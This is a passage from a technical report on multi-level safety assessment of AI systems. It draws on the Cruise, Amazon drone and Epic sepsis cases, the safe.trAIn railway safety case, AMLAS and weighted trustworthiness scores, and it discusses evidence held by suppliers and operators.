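| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a first stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a fault response |
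| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. The car would have had to request full braking the moment the pedestrian landed in its lane to miss her, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. The car correctly tracked both her and the Nissan, but its software did not consider that they might collide. Exponent counted this failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor.

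The dragging had a different cause. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The collision detection software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after this kind of side impact. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was labelled wrongly on the map, so the car moved off to look for a suitable place to stop.

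Most of this belongs to the component level, where sensors, map and decision rules interact. The classifier had also lost track of the pedestrian as she tumbled, but Exponent found that this did not affect the car's decision to pull over, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle the same way after a collision. Improving the pedestrian classifier alone would therefore not have changed that rule. The application-level question was whether a car that has hit someone should ever move before it has located that person.

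The car stopped dragging the woman only because her body happened to slow one wheel until its rotation no longer matched the others, which a monitor registered as a fault. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view the whole time.

In its recall notice, Cruise said the defect could recur with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path. The recall did not resolve whether the cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians in general, which the US road safety regulator NHTSA was also investigating. Its investigation drew on two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

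The organisational failures that Quinn Emanuel described came after the injury. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff then met regulators and played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of intent to deceive, and blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

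Information had also spread slowly within Cruise. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees received no notice until 6:28. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and the pictures were in a company database by 2:23. Two remote assistants had noticed the car moving after the impact, according to interview notes, but nobody at Cruise appears to have asked them about it for more than a week.

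Neither report examined how Cruise managed safety before the crash. Exponent excluded the company's safety systems and culture, and Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to engineers. As a result, nobody established who had approved the pull-over rule, or whether anyone had tested it with a person on the ground. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included GM and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

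### Three accidents with uncrewed aircraft

In December 2024, an Amazon delivery drone on a test flight in Oregon cut the power to its six propellers 66 metres above the ground and fell. A second one did the same four minutes later. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which draws on NTSB documents, faulty lidar readings had caused the software to register a landing. A recent software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, earlier models had metal "squat switches" that confirmed a landing by touch, but Amazon had removed them.

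The accounts differ on the weather. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites the NTSB's final report as recording no rain in the area that day. If that is right, the drones were vulnerable not only in rain. Either way, the component-level fault was that a wrong reading from one kind of sensor was enough to stop the propellers in flight. At the organisation level, the published accounts do not establish which tests Amazon repeated before it released the new software.

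The other two accidents involved wrong information about obstacles. NTSB Reports (2026), an independent website that republishes NTSB records, describes a 2026 crash in which a Pelican Cargo aircraft hit a tree while landing. The tree was about 4.5 metres taller than those around it, and the operator had missed it when planning the flight. The NTSB listed the probable cause as an incorrect obstacle height. The aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor that could have detected the tree and triggered an aborted landing.

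In October 2025, two Amazon drones flew into the same crane in Arizona. The drone operator's staff scanned the surroundings from a rooftop twice a day. According to NTSB Reports (2025), they did that morning's scan at 6:58, when the way was clear. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone hit it at 9:49. The second arrived while the crane operator was still assessing the first strike. The NTSB has published the facts but no probable cause. Even so, the procedure had a clear weakness, because a crane can go up in half an hour and the next scan was not due until about midday.

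No published account of these accidents mentions a trained model. The accidents are still relevant to AI assessment because a driverless train also relies on a map, rules for acting on sensor readings, and assumptions about how quickly its surroundings change.

### A sepsis model in use

Accident reports describe single events, while hospital records let researchers count a model's successes as well as its failures. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into a widely used electronic record system, estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a test of the model on 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospital stays.

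The team measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%.

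Results differed greatly at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of this first version. The same formula can therefore be useful in one hospital and worse than guessing in another. Some of the spread may come from how researchers evaluate it. If they use each patient's highest score from the whole stay, a score that rises only after doctors have started treatment can count as a success even though it gave no early warning.

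Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients and the second as a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the largest test of the new version among these studies, followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. It also found large differences between institutions and many false alerts.

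A model can have a high AUC and still produce many false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients develop it. A model that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others produces 160 correct alerts and 980 false ones. Whether nurses can cope with about seven alerts for every case detected depends on staffing and on what they have to do in response to each alert, which are application-level matters.

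The first version failed partly for organisational reasons. The four-system study reports that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, and it recommends local validation. A hospital that validated the model locally would have discovered the poor AUC before any nurse received an alert. These studies do not show how many patients were harmed, since doctors often recognise sepsis without the model.

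### What accident evidence cannot establish

Investigations are good at revealing assumptions that one group made and another did not know about or could not meet. Uber's engineers assumed that the operator would be attentive, but its managers did little to ensure this. Cruise's pull-over rule depended on the car correctly locating the person. Testing only one level could easily miss such problems.

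Accidents are a poor guide to how often each level fails. Suppose that investigators find weak supervision in nine of every ten accidents. Whether this matters depends on how common weak supervision is among all operators:

risk relative to average = (share of accidents with the weakness) / (share of all operations with the weakness).

Suppose 90% of accidents involve weak supervision. If 90% of all operations also have weak supervision, those operations have only an average accident risk. If only 30% do, their risk is three times the average. Investigators rarely know how common weak supervision is across all operations, because nobody investigates the companies that had no accident.

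The small number of events makes this worse. Cruise described the October collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At 95% confidence, one event in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. Dividing that event among four levels would produce no meaningful rates.

Near misses would provide more data, but people report them unevenly. NASA collects voluntary reports of aviation incidents and warns users not to infer from them how common a problem is. *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks*, by the safety investigation body HSSIB, found that lessons about electronic prescribing systems often spread through informal networks and may not reach every English hospital. HSSIB is now studying AI that transcribes medical conversations and expects to publish in summer 2027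 (HSSIB's *The use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*).

Hindsight also affects the findings. Once investigators know that a woman died, every change of label in the preceding five seconds looks like a warning, but Uber's system had probably relabelled many other objects on the same drive without consequences. A finding is more convincing if it rests on something the company had on record before the accident, such as Uber's 18 phone violations. Findings also depend on the investigation's remit. The NTSB examined safety culture and found it inadequate, whereas the two Cruise reports did not cover safety management, so any faults in it were outside their scope.

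### What a four-level assessment would have caught

The table gives a judgement on each main failure, assuming competent assessors with access to the company's records.

| Failure | How an assessor could have found it | Would it have been caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks | Compare the software's requirements with the operators' training | Very probably |
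| Uber: object history lost when the label changed | Feed changing labels into the tracking software | Probably |
| Uber: operators using phones | Sample the cabin video | Very probably, as a pattern |
| Cruise: car moves with a person underneath | Test the response to an impact with someone lying in the road | Only if analysts thought of the case |
| Cruise: lane edge labelled wrongly | Check the map against the street | Only with a check of that street |
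| Amazon: propellers stop after a false landing signal | Inject wrong lidar readings in flight | Probably |
| Amazon: crane raised between scans | Ask how quickly obstacles can appear | Probably |
| Epic: poor accuracy at a new hospital | Test on the hospital's past patients | Very probably |

Failures are easiest to catch when another part of the organisation already has the evidence. The Cruise case is harder because it required an unusual sequence of events: another driver's collision, a person thrown into the lane, one visible leg and a map error. Analysts using STPA might have identified the general hazard without predicting the collision, by asking when a command to move off would be dangerous.

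Assessment at these four levels cannot prevent or predict every failure. No assessment of the Cruise car would have prevented the Nissan from hitting the pedestrian, and the Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian might still have happened. An audit could have found that Cruise's emergency plan was too cumbersome to use, but it could hardly have predicted that the company's leaders would show regulators a video instead of explaining the accident themselves.

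The NTSB also criticised Arizona for not reviewing a safety plan before letting Uber test with an operator on board. Ladj and Boussif treat laws as inputs to the organisation level, so an assessor following their scheme would check whether Uber complied with Arizona's rules, but those rules required almost nothing on this point. Tonk and colleagues' control diagram has a layer for legislatures and regulators, so an analyst using it would at least have reason to ask what happens when the regulator gives no instructions.

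## Complete safety cases: combining evidence from the four levels

An assessor has to read different groups' evidence together to find gaps between one group's assumptions and another's. A complete safety case combines that evidence in one argument. The safe.trAIn project wrote one for the driverless regional train as an example, not for approval, and had assessors review it.

### The safe.trAIn project

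Siemens led the project from January 2022 to March 2025. It reported a budget of about €23 million and 17 partners. The partners included Fraunhofer, two universities, the standards bodies DIN and VDE, several software firms, and three TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical equipment. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the final report of TÜV Rheinland's railway subsidiary, lists 16 partners, none of which operates a railway. The project therefore had little chance to gather organisation-level evidence from a railway operator.

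The safety case covered only certain functions and the problems specific to AI. In Fraunhofer's final report, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe detailed arguments for two parts of the train's perception system, the track detector and a fusion component. Missing test data delayed the work. Although the partners extended the project by three months, the final safety case was ready only near the end, so the assessors had to start late.

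### From a concern to a requirement

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which starts with a list of "AI safety concerns", AI-specific problems that could make a system less safe. For each concern, engineers write narrower goals for their own system, then requirements that can be verified as met or not met. For each requirement, they choose a metric or other measure to check it and the stage of development at which to apply it.

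In the main example, a network decides for each pixel of a camera image whether it belongs to the track. One labeller might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track, which would confuse the network. The requirements for labels cover both the process and the result:

- Labellers follow quality guidelines and pass a test on them.
- An inspector reviews more than x% of the labels.
- A network trained on deliberately damaged labels scores within a set margin of one trained on accurate labels.
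- Software looks for suspicious labels, and people correct them or remove the images.

For synthetic images, one requirement is

|score on real images − score on synthetic images| ≤ ε,

where experts in AI, safety and railways agree on ε beforehand. Equal scores are weak evidence by themselves, because a network could fail at night on real images and in fog on synthetic ones. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore also compare the activity inside the network for both kinds of image. But developers use synthetic images mainly for situations they can rarely photograph, such as a person lying on the track at night, and there they have few real images for either comparison.

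The robustness requirements set a separate minimum score for each condition, such as sensor noise, droplets on the lens or a partly hidden track. Schnitzer and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks on the network because these are very unlikely according to the project's risk analysis. An operator would need to review that assumption whenever the threat changed.

Schnitzer and colleagues write the thresholds as symbols, and the project never settled their values. Weiß and colleagues report that the partners could therefore judge only qualitatively how well the metrics supported the safety case. They also found no established way to decide how many metrics are enough for one property. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that, even with thresholds, dealing with every concern would not give an estimate of the probability of harm. The method also has no step that relates the completed list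 of concerns to the train's target of 1% missed obstacles.

### Twenty-two concerns at four levels

Zeller and Schnitzer list 22 concerns for the train and assign them to stages of development. The table sorts 21 of them by the level where most of the work would be done. This sorting is partly a matter of judgement.

| Level | Metrics | Process records | Hardware or field tests | Not shown to be resolved |
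|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | – | Development documents, choice of data sources, transparency to stakeholders | – | – |
| Application | – | ODD specification, planning of performance requirements | Operational data | Corner cases, data drift |
| Component | – | Integration | AI-related hardware | – |
| Model | Data bias, labels, data representation, data splitting, over- and underfitting, explainability, robustness | Understanding of the data, model design | – | Synthetic data, uncertainty |

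Engineers specify the ODD during system design. They deal with bias, labels, representation and splitting while preparing the data, and with fitting, explainability and robustness while training and verifying the model. At the integration stage, they apply established practices for safety-critical software. During system testing, they measure the network's speed on the train's computer and try the function on a test track or in shadow mode, in which it runs during normal service without controlling the train.

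All seven concerns in the metrics column belong to the model level. At the other levels, the project relied on documents, reviews and physical tests. An assessor who asked only for metrics would therefore learn a lot about the network but very little about the ODD or the choice of data sources. The first three columns of evidence also list concerns for which Zeller and Schnitzer think suitable methods exist. Without agreed thresholds, a metric in the table does not count as a passed test.

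The project could not show that it had resolved four concerns:

- **Synthetic data.** The partners developed a theoretical argument for handling the gap between synthetic and real data but could not demonstrate that the gap was harmless. Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had done so for any system.
- **Corner cases.** Engineers would need a way to find the rare, difficult cases in the ODD, evidence that the model handles them, and a monitor that reliably recognises situations missing from the training data.
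- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address the separate uncertainties that come from the operating domain, from noise in the data and from gaps in what the model has learned.
- **Data drift.** The train would need a monitor that notices in real time when operating conditions or the model's performance change significantly. Published methods exist, but the project had not applied them to the train.

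Most of these concerns involve several levels. Progress at one level would not resolve the concern about corner cases, because application analysts have to identify the situations, the model team has to test the model on them, and the component needs a monitor for those that nobody identified.

The remaining concern is concept drift, a change in the correct answer for a given input. Zeller and Schnitzer judged it irrelevant because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. Excluding it is reasonable only while the railway keeps the same definition of an obstacle. If the railway decided that trains must also brake for large dogs, the same image would need a different response.

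### What the assessors concluded

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reports, from an assessor's perspective, that the system did not yet achieve the required detection range of 600 metres. At a constant braking rate of 1 m/s², that range would let a train stop from about 125 km/h, ignoring reaction time. The evidence was also less mature than it would be for conventional software. TÜV NORD considered the procedure suitable in principle but wanted the partners to carry it out more completely and thoroughly in many places, above all by proving that their measures were as effective as claimed.

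The project had not examined the tools used to build the model. This gap is more serious for machine learning than for ordinary programming, because the training software produces the function from examples and an error in it is harder to notice. TÜV NORD also found that assessing such a system relies less on checking against rules and more on individual expert judgement. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different conclusions from the same file.

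The current software standard for railways makes approval harder still. According to Röhrig, EN 50716 recommends against AI and machine learning at all four safety integrity levels. A developer who uses them anyway has to justify the departure for the particular application and prove that each measure is effective. The rules for the whole train, including EN 50126 and the EU's risk assessment regulation, apply unchanged.

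TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland were partners in the project and helped to set its test criteria, so their reviews were less independent than an approval would require. If anything, this makes their criticism more credible. Other partners have gone on to practical trials. Global Railway Review quotes Marc Ludwig of Siemens Mobility as saying that the AutomatedTrain project "demonstrates that fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible", and describes the project's work on approval as groundwork.

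### An earlier case for pedestrian braking

safe.trAIn's partners could look back on a smaller safety case from 2022. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS, the York method, to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues published both the software and the safety case, and believed theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers.

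AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence, from safety requirements to test results. Borg and colleagues produced them for one learned component in a deliberately minimal ODD, and the safety case was still large. A train with four learned components might need up to 136 pieces, although the components could share some, such as the ODD description.

Borg and colleagues concluded that their evidence was sufficient, but Zeller and Schnitzer call the argument "huge" and doubt whether it is complete and detailed enough. To settle this disagreement, an assessor has to judge the contents of each of the 34 documents, which is harder than confirming that they all exist.

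SMIRK's developers trained it on simulated images and used it in a simulator, so they also avoided one of the train's hardest problems, which is showing that performance carries over to real cameras. Their safety case is a useful example of how to construct an argument, but it is not evidence that a comparable argument would succeed on a road or railway.

Borg and colleagues found that synthetic data caused problems even within the simulator, particularly by limiting the validity of negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. One likely reason is that a simulated street contains only objects someone has modelled, whereas a real one also has torn posters and oddly shaped bins that a detector might mistake for a person. The team also needed internal training to understand the scores used in object detection. Finally, they advise the whole project team to agree on the formula for choosing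 between candidate models, because the formula sets how many extra false alarms are acceptable for fewer missed pedestrians.

### Structured arguments and weighted scores

In a structured argument such as theirs, or one that follows the SACE tiers, a claim holds only if all the claims it depends on hold. A failed claim about night detection therefore cannot be offset by excellent documentation. The argument is also demanding. If a case depends on 20 claims and assessors are 99% confident in each, their confidence that all 20 are true is

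0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%,

provided that their doubts are independent. Depending on how the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. And if engineers forgot a necessary claim, even 20 true ones would not be enough.

The Confiance.ai programme proposes a weighted score. Assessors arrange the attributes of trustworthiness in a tree and measure those at the ends of the branches. Mattioli and colleagues then combine the resulting indicators on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the property is completely absent and 1 that it fully satisfies the stakeholders. The combination may use a minimum, a mean, a weighted sum or a more complex formula. Work on the combination step was still in progress in 2023.

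In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues call the combined attributes "macro-attributes" and name six: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. Assessors can judge a basic attribute without a metric by using an "expected proof", such as a document. The tree can therefore include evidence from all four levels, but someone still has to decide what score to give a good training record.

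The invented example below compares two versions of an obstacle detector. The railway requires a weighted average of at least 0.80.

| Attribute | Weight | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by day | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Detection at night | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Response time | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Explainability | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.81** | **0.84** |
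| **Lowest score** | | **0.75** | **0.40** |

The new version has a higher average, but its night detection is much worse. If the railway also requires at least 0.70 for every attribute, the old version passes and the new one fails. Without such a minimum, the total can be as high as 1 − w even if an attribute with weight w scores zero. Here, a detector that never found anyone at night could still reach a total of exactly 0.80.

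Mattioli and colleagues suggest the Choquet integral, which lets the value of one attribute depend on another. Suppose day and night detection are each worth 0.3 alone but 1 together. Both reach at least 0.40 in the new version, and only day detection reaches the next 0.58, so the combined score is

0.40 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.3 ≈ 0.57.

A simple mean of the two would be 0.69. The integral gives a lower score because the two values are unequal, but a detector that detected nothing at night would still get 0.29. A function that could kill someone needs a separate minimum, whatever formula the assessors choose.

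Taking the minimum exposes only attributes that have their own row. Assessors therefore have to set limits where the measurements are made, before combining the results. They also have to connect the scale to the hazard, for example by assigning a score of 0.70 to the highest miss rate the application allows.

Scoring is still useful when a safety argument shows that two detectors are both acceptable, because the argument usually can't show which one is better. Someone then has to weigh fewer false alarms against clearer explanations, and a scoring formula puts those preferences in writing, where the operator and the safety staff can challenge them. SMIRK's developers used a structured argument for safety but still needed a scoring formula to select a model. It makes sense to first reject every version that misses a safety limit, then use scores only to choose among the rest.

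### What expires after a change

Both methods describe a system as it was when engineers collected the evidence. Awadid and colleagues want the assessment to continue with regular updates. To know what to update, a company has to record which versions of the model, camera, software and ODD each result depends on. The table traces four changes through the levels.

| Change | Organisation | Application | Component | Model |
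|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Approve the release and any new data source | Review restrictions based on the old model's weaknesses | Repeat timing, fusion and fault tests that use the network's output | Repeat all tests of the trained network |
| New camera | Update purchasing and maintenance procedures | Compare the new detection range with stopping distances | Repeat calibration, timing and fault tests | Test on new recordings and retrain if necessary |
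| New line | Update staff training and operating rules | Repeat the hazard analysis and revise the ODD and targets | Check the map, the sensors' range and the fallback | Keep results for familiar conditions and test new ones |
| New supplier | Repeat the supplier audit | Keep the hazards if the function is unchanged, and look for new ones | Repeat all tests if the product is new | Repeat all tests if the network is new |

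Retraining changes the model, but its effects can reach the application level. Suppose the old network misses 1% of people, mostly crouching track workers, so the railway makes trains slow down near worksites. The new network also misses 1%, but mostly children. The speed restrictions are now in the wrong places, and trains pass the level crossing beside a school at full speed.

A new camera can invalidate the old miss rates even if the model's weights stay the same. If its range is shorter, the application team has to lower the train's speed or reject the camera. The old hazard list is still a good starting point, but the new camera may fail in ways the list doesn't cover, such as overheating in direct sun.

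Assessment of a new line starts at the application level. If the line has more curves and a mountain pass, analysts must add conditions to the ODD and recalculate the targets. The model team must then identify which conditions its tests never covered. Shadow mode is useful here because a driver still controls the train. It will reveal frequent false alarms within days, but encounters with people are too rare to produce a reliable miss rate quickly.

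If another company buys the detector's supplier and continues to make the same detector, the technical results still apply, but the operator has to find out whether the people who understood them have stayed and whether the new owner follows the same release procedure. If the operator switches to a different supplier's product, it can keep its description of the line and most of its hazard analysis, but it needs new evidence for the component and the model.

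safe.trAIn generated many of its metrics automatically in its development software, which would make frequent retraining more practical. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, some metrics still need an expert to interpret them, and software cannot produce process evidence such as reviews, though it can generate part of the documentation. A company that simply reruns its pipeline after every change will therefore have fresh results for the network beside old judgements about the ODD and the design. It should also treat a new version of the training software as a change in its own right, given TÜV NORD's warning about tools.

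### When three companies hold the evidence

The table assumes that someone can see all the evidence. In a commercial project, the detector's supplier typically has the training data, the weights and the detailed test results. The integrator, often the train manufacturer, has the results for sensors, timing and brakes. The operator knows the line, the staff and the incidents. safe.trAIn offers little guidance on this division because its partners shared an environment for models and data, which competing companies would be less willing to do.

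A supplier can keep its images secret and still provide a useful claim if it states the conditions precisely. Suppose it reports that the detector misses 0.7% of people who are at least 50 pixels tall. The operator needs the miss rate for everyone on the track while the train can still stop, and a tenth of those people appear smaller than 50 pixels. The supplier has shown nothing about them, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from

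0.9 × 0.7% ≈ 0.6% to 0.9 × 0.7% + 10% ≈ 10.6%.

Even if each company presented a correct report, the combined safety case would still have a large gap. The integrator is best placed to notice it, because only the integrator knows how large a person appears in the installed camera's image at the stopping distance.

Awadid and colleagues include supplier agreements among the processes that affect trustworthiness. For the train, the contract should require the supplier to announce changes before delivery and to let an independent assessor examine the data and test records under a confidentiality agreement.

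The operator must also send information back to the supplier. If a train fails to detect a fallen tree, the supplier can use the operator's recording to find similar weaknesses. The contract should therefore cover the use of recordings from service, including the privacy of people who appear in them. It should also require a third party to keep a copy of the essential records, because a train may run for decades and outlast its software supplier.

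### Bought-in models with closed training data

The supplier may itself lack part of the evidence. Many developers start from a pretrained model made by another company and adapt it with a smaller data set of their own. If that company keeps the original data secret, the supplier can answer the concerns about data sources, understanding, bias, labels, representation and splitting only for the images it added. Faster R-CNN, the starting point in the Europe's Rail experiments, is easier to assess because anyone can inspect the COCO photographs used to train it.

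The model's behaviour can still be tested. Passing the test of 299 encounters without a miss supports the 1% claim whether or not the training data are public. The verification team has to use new, unpublished recordings, preferably made after the maker finished the model, because older public images may have been in the undisclosed training set. The supplier also needs a fixed copy of the weights. If the maker could update the model remotely, the test results might no longer apply, and nobody at the railway would know.

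Closed training data become a bigger obstacle as the target gets stricter. Without access to the data, testers can't look for conditions that the training set barely covers and concentrate on those, so they have to guess where the model is weak. Behavioural tests are also unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger, such as a clothing pattern that an attacker has taught the model to ignore.

safe.trAIn's experience with CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, shows how to test such a model for a specific task. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training images. Fraunhofer used it to describe people in railway and street scenes by age, clothing and other features, so that software could search for groups that a person detector often missed. People labelled some of the images independently to check CLIP's answers.

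Weiß and colleagues report that CLIP did well on synthetic images but clearly worse on real ones. It recognised age and gender fairly reliably and had difficulty with less conspicuous features, including accessories and posture. Posture matters a great deal on a railway. Suppose that a detector misses 30% of 100 crouching people and 1% of 900 standing people. If CLIP recognises only 40 of the crouching people and mistakes 90 standing people for crouching ones, the apparent miss rate for crouching people is

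(0.30 × 40 + 0.01 × 90) / 130 ≈ 10%.

The detector's worst weakness then looks only a third as bad as it is. Fraunhofer could discover CLIP's difficulty with posture without access to CLIP's training data because people had labelled the same images. A railway supplier can test any bought-in model this way if it checks each feature the safety case relies on and uses images from its own cameras.
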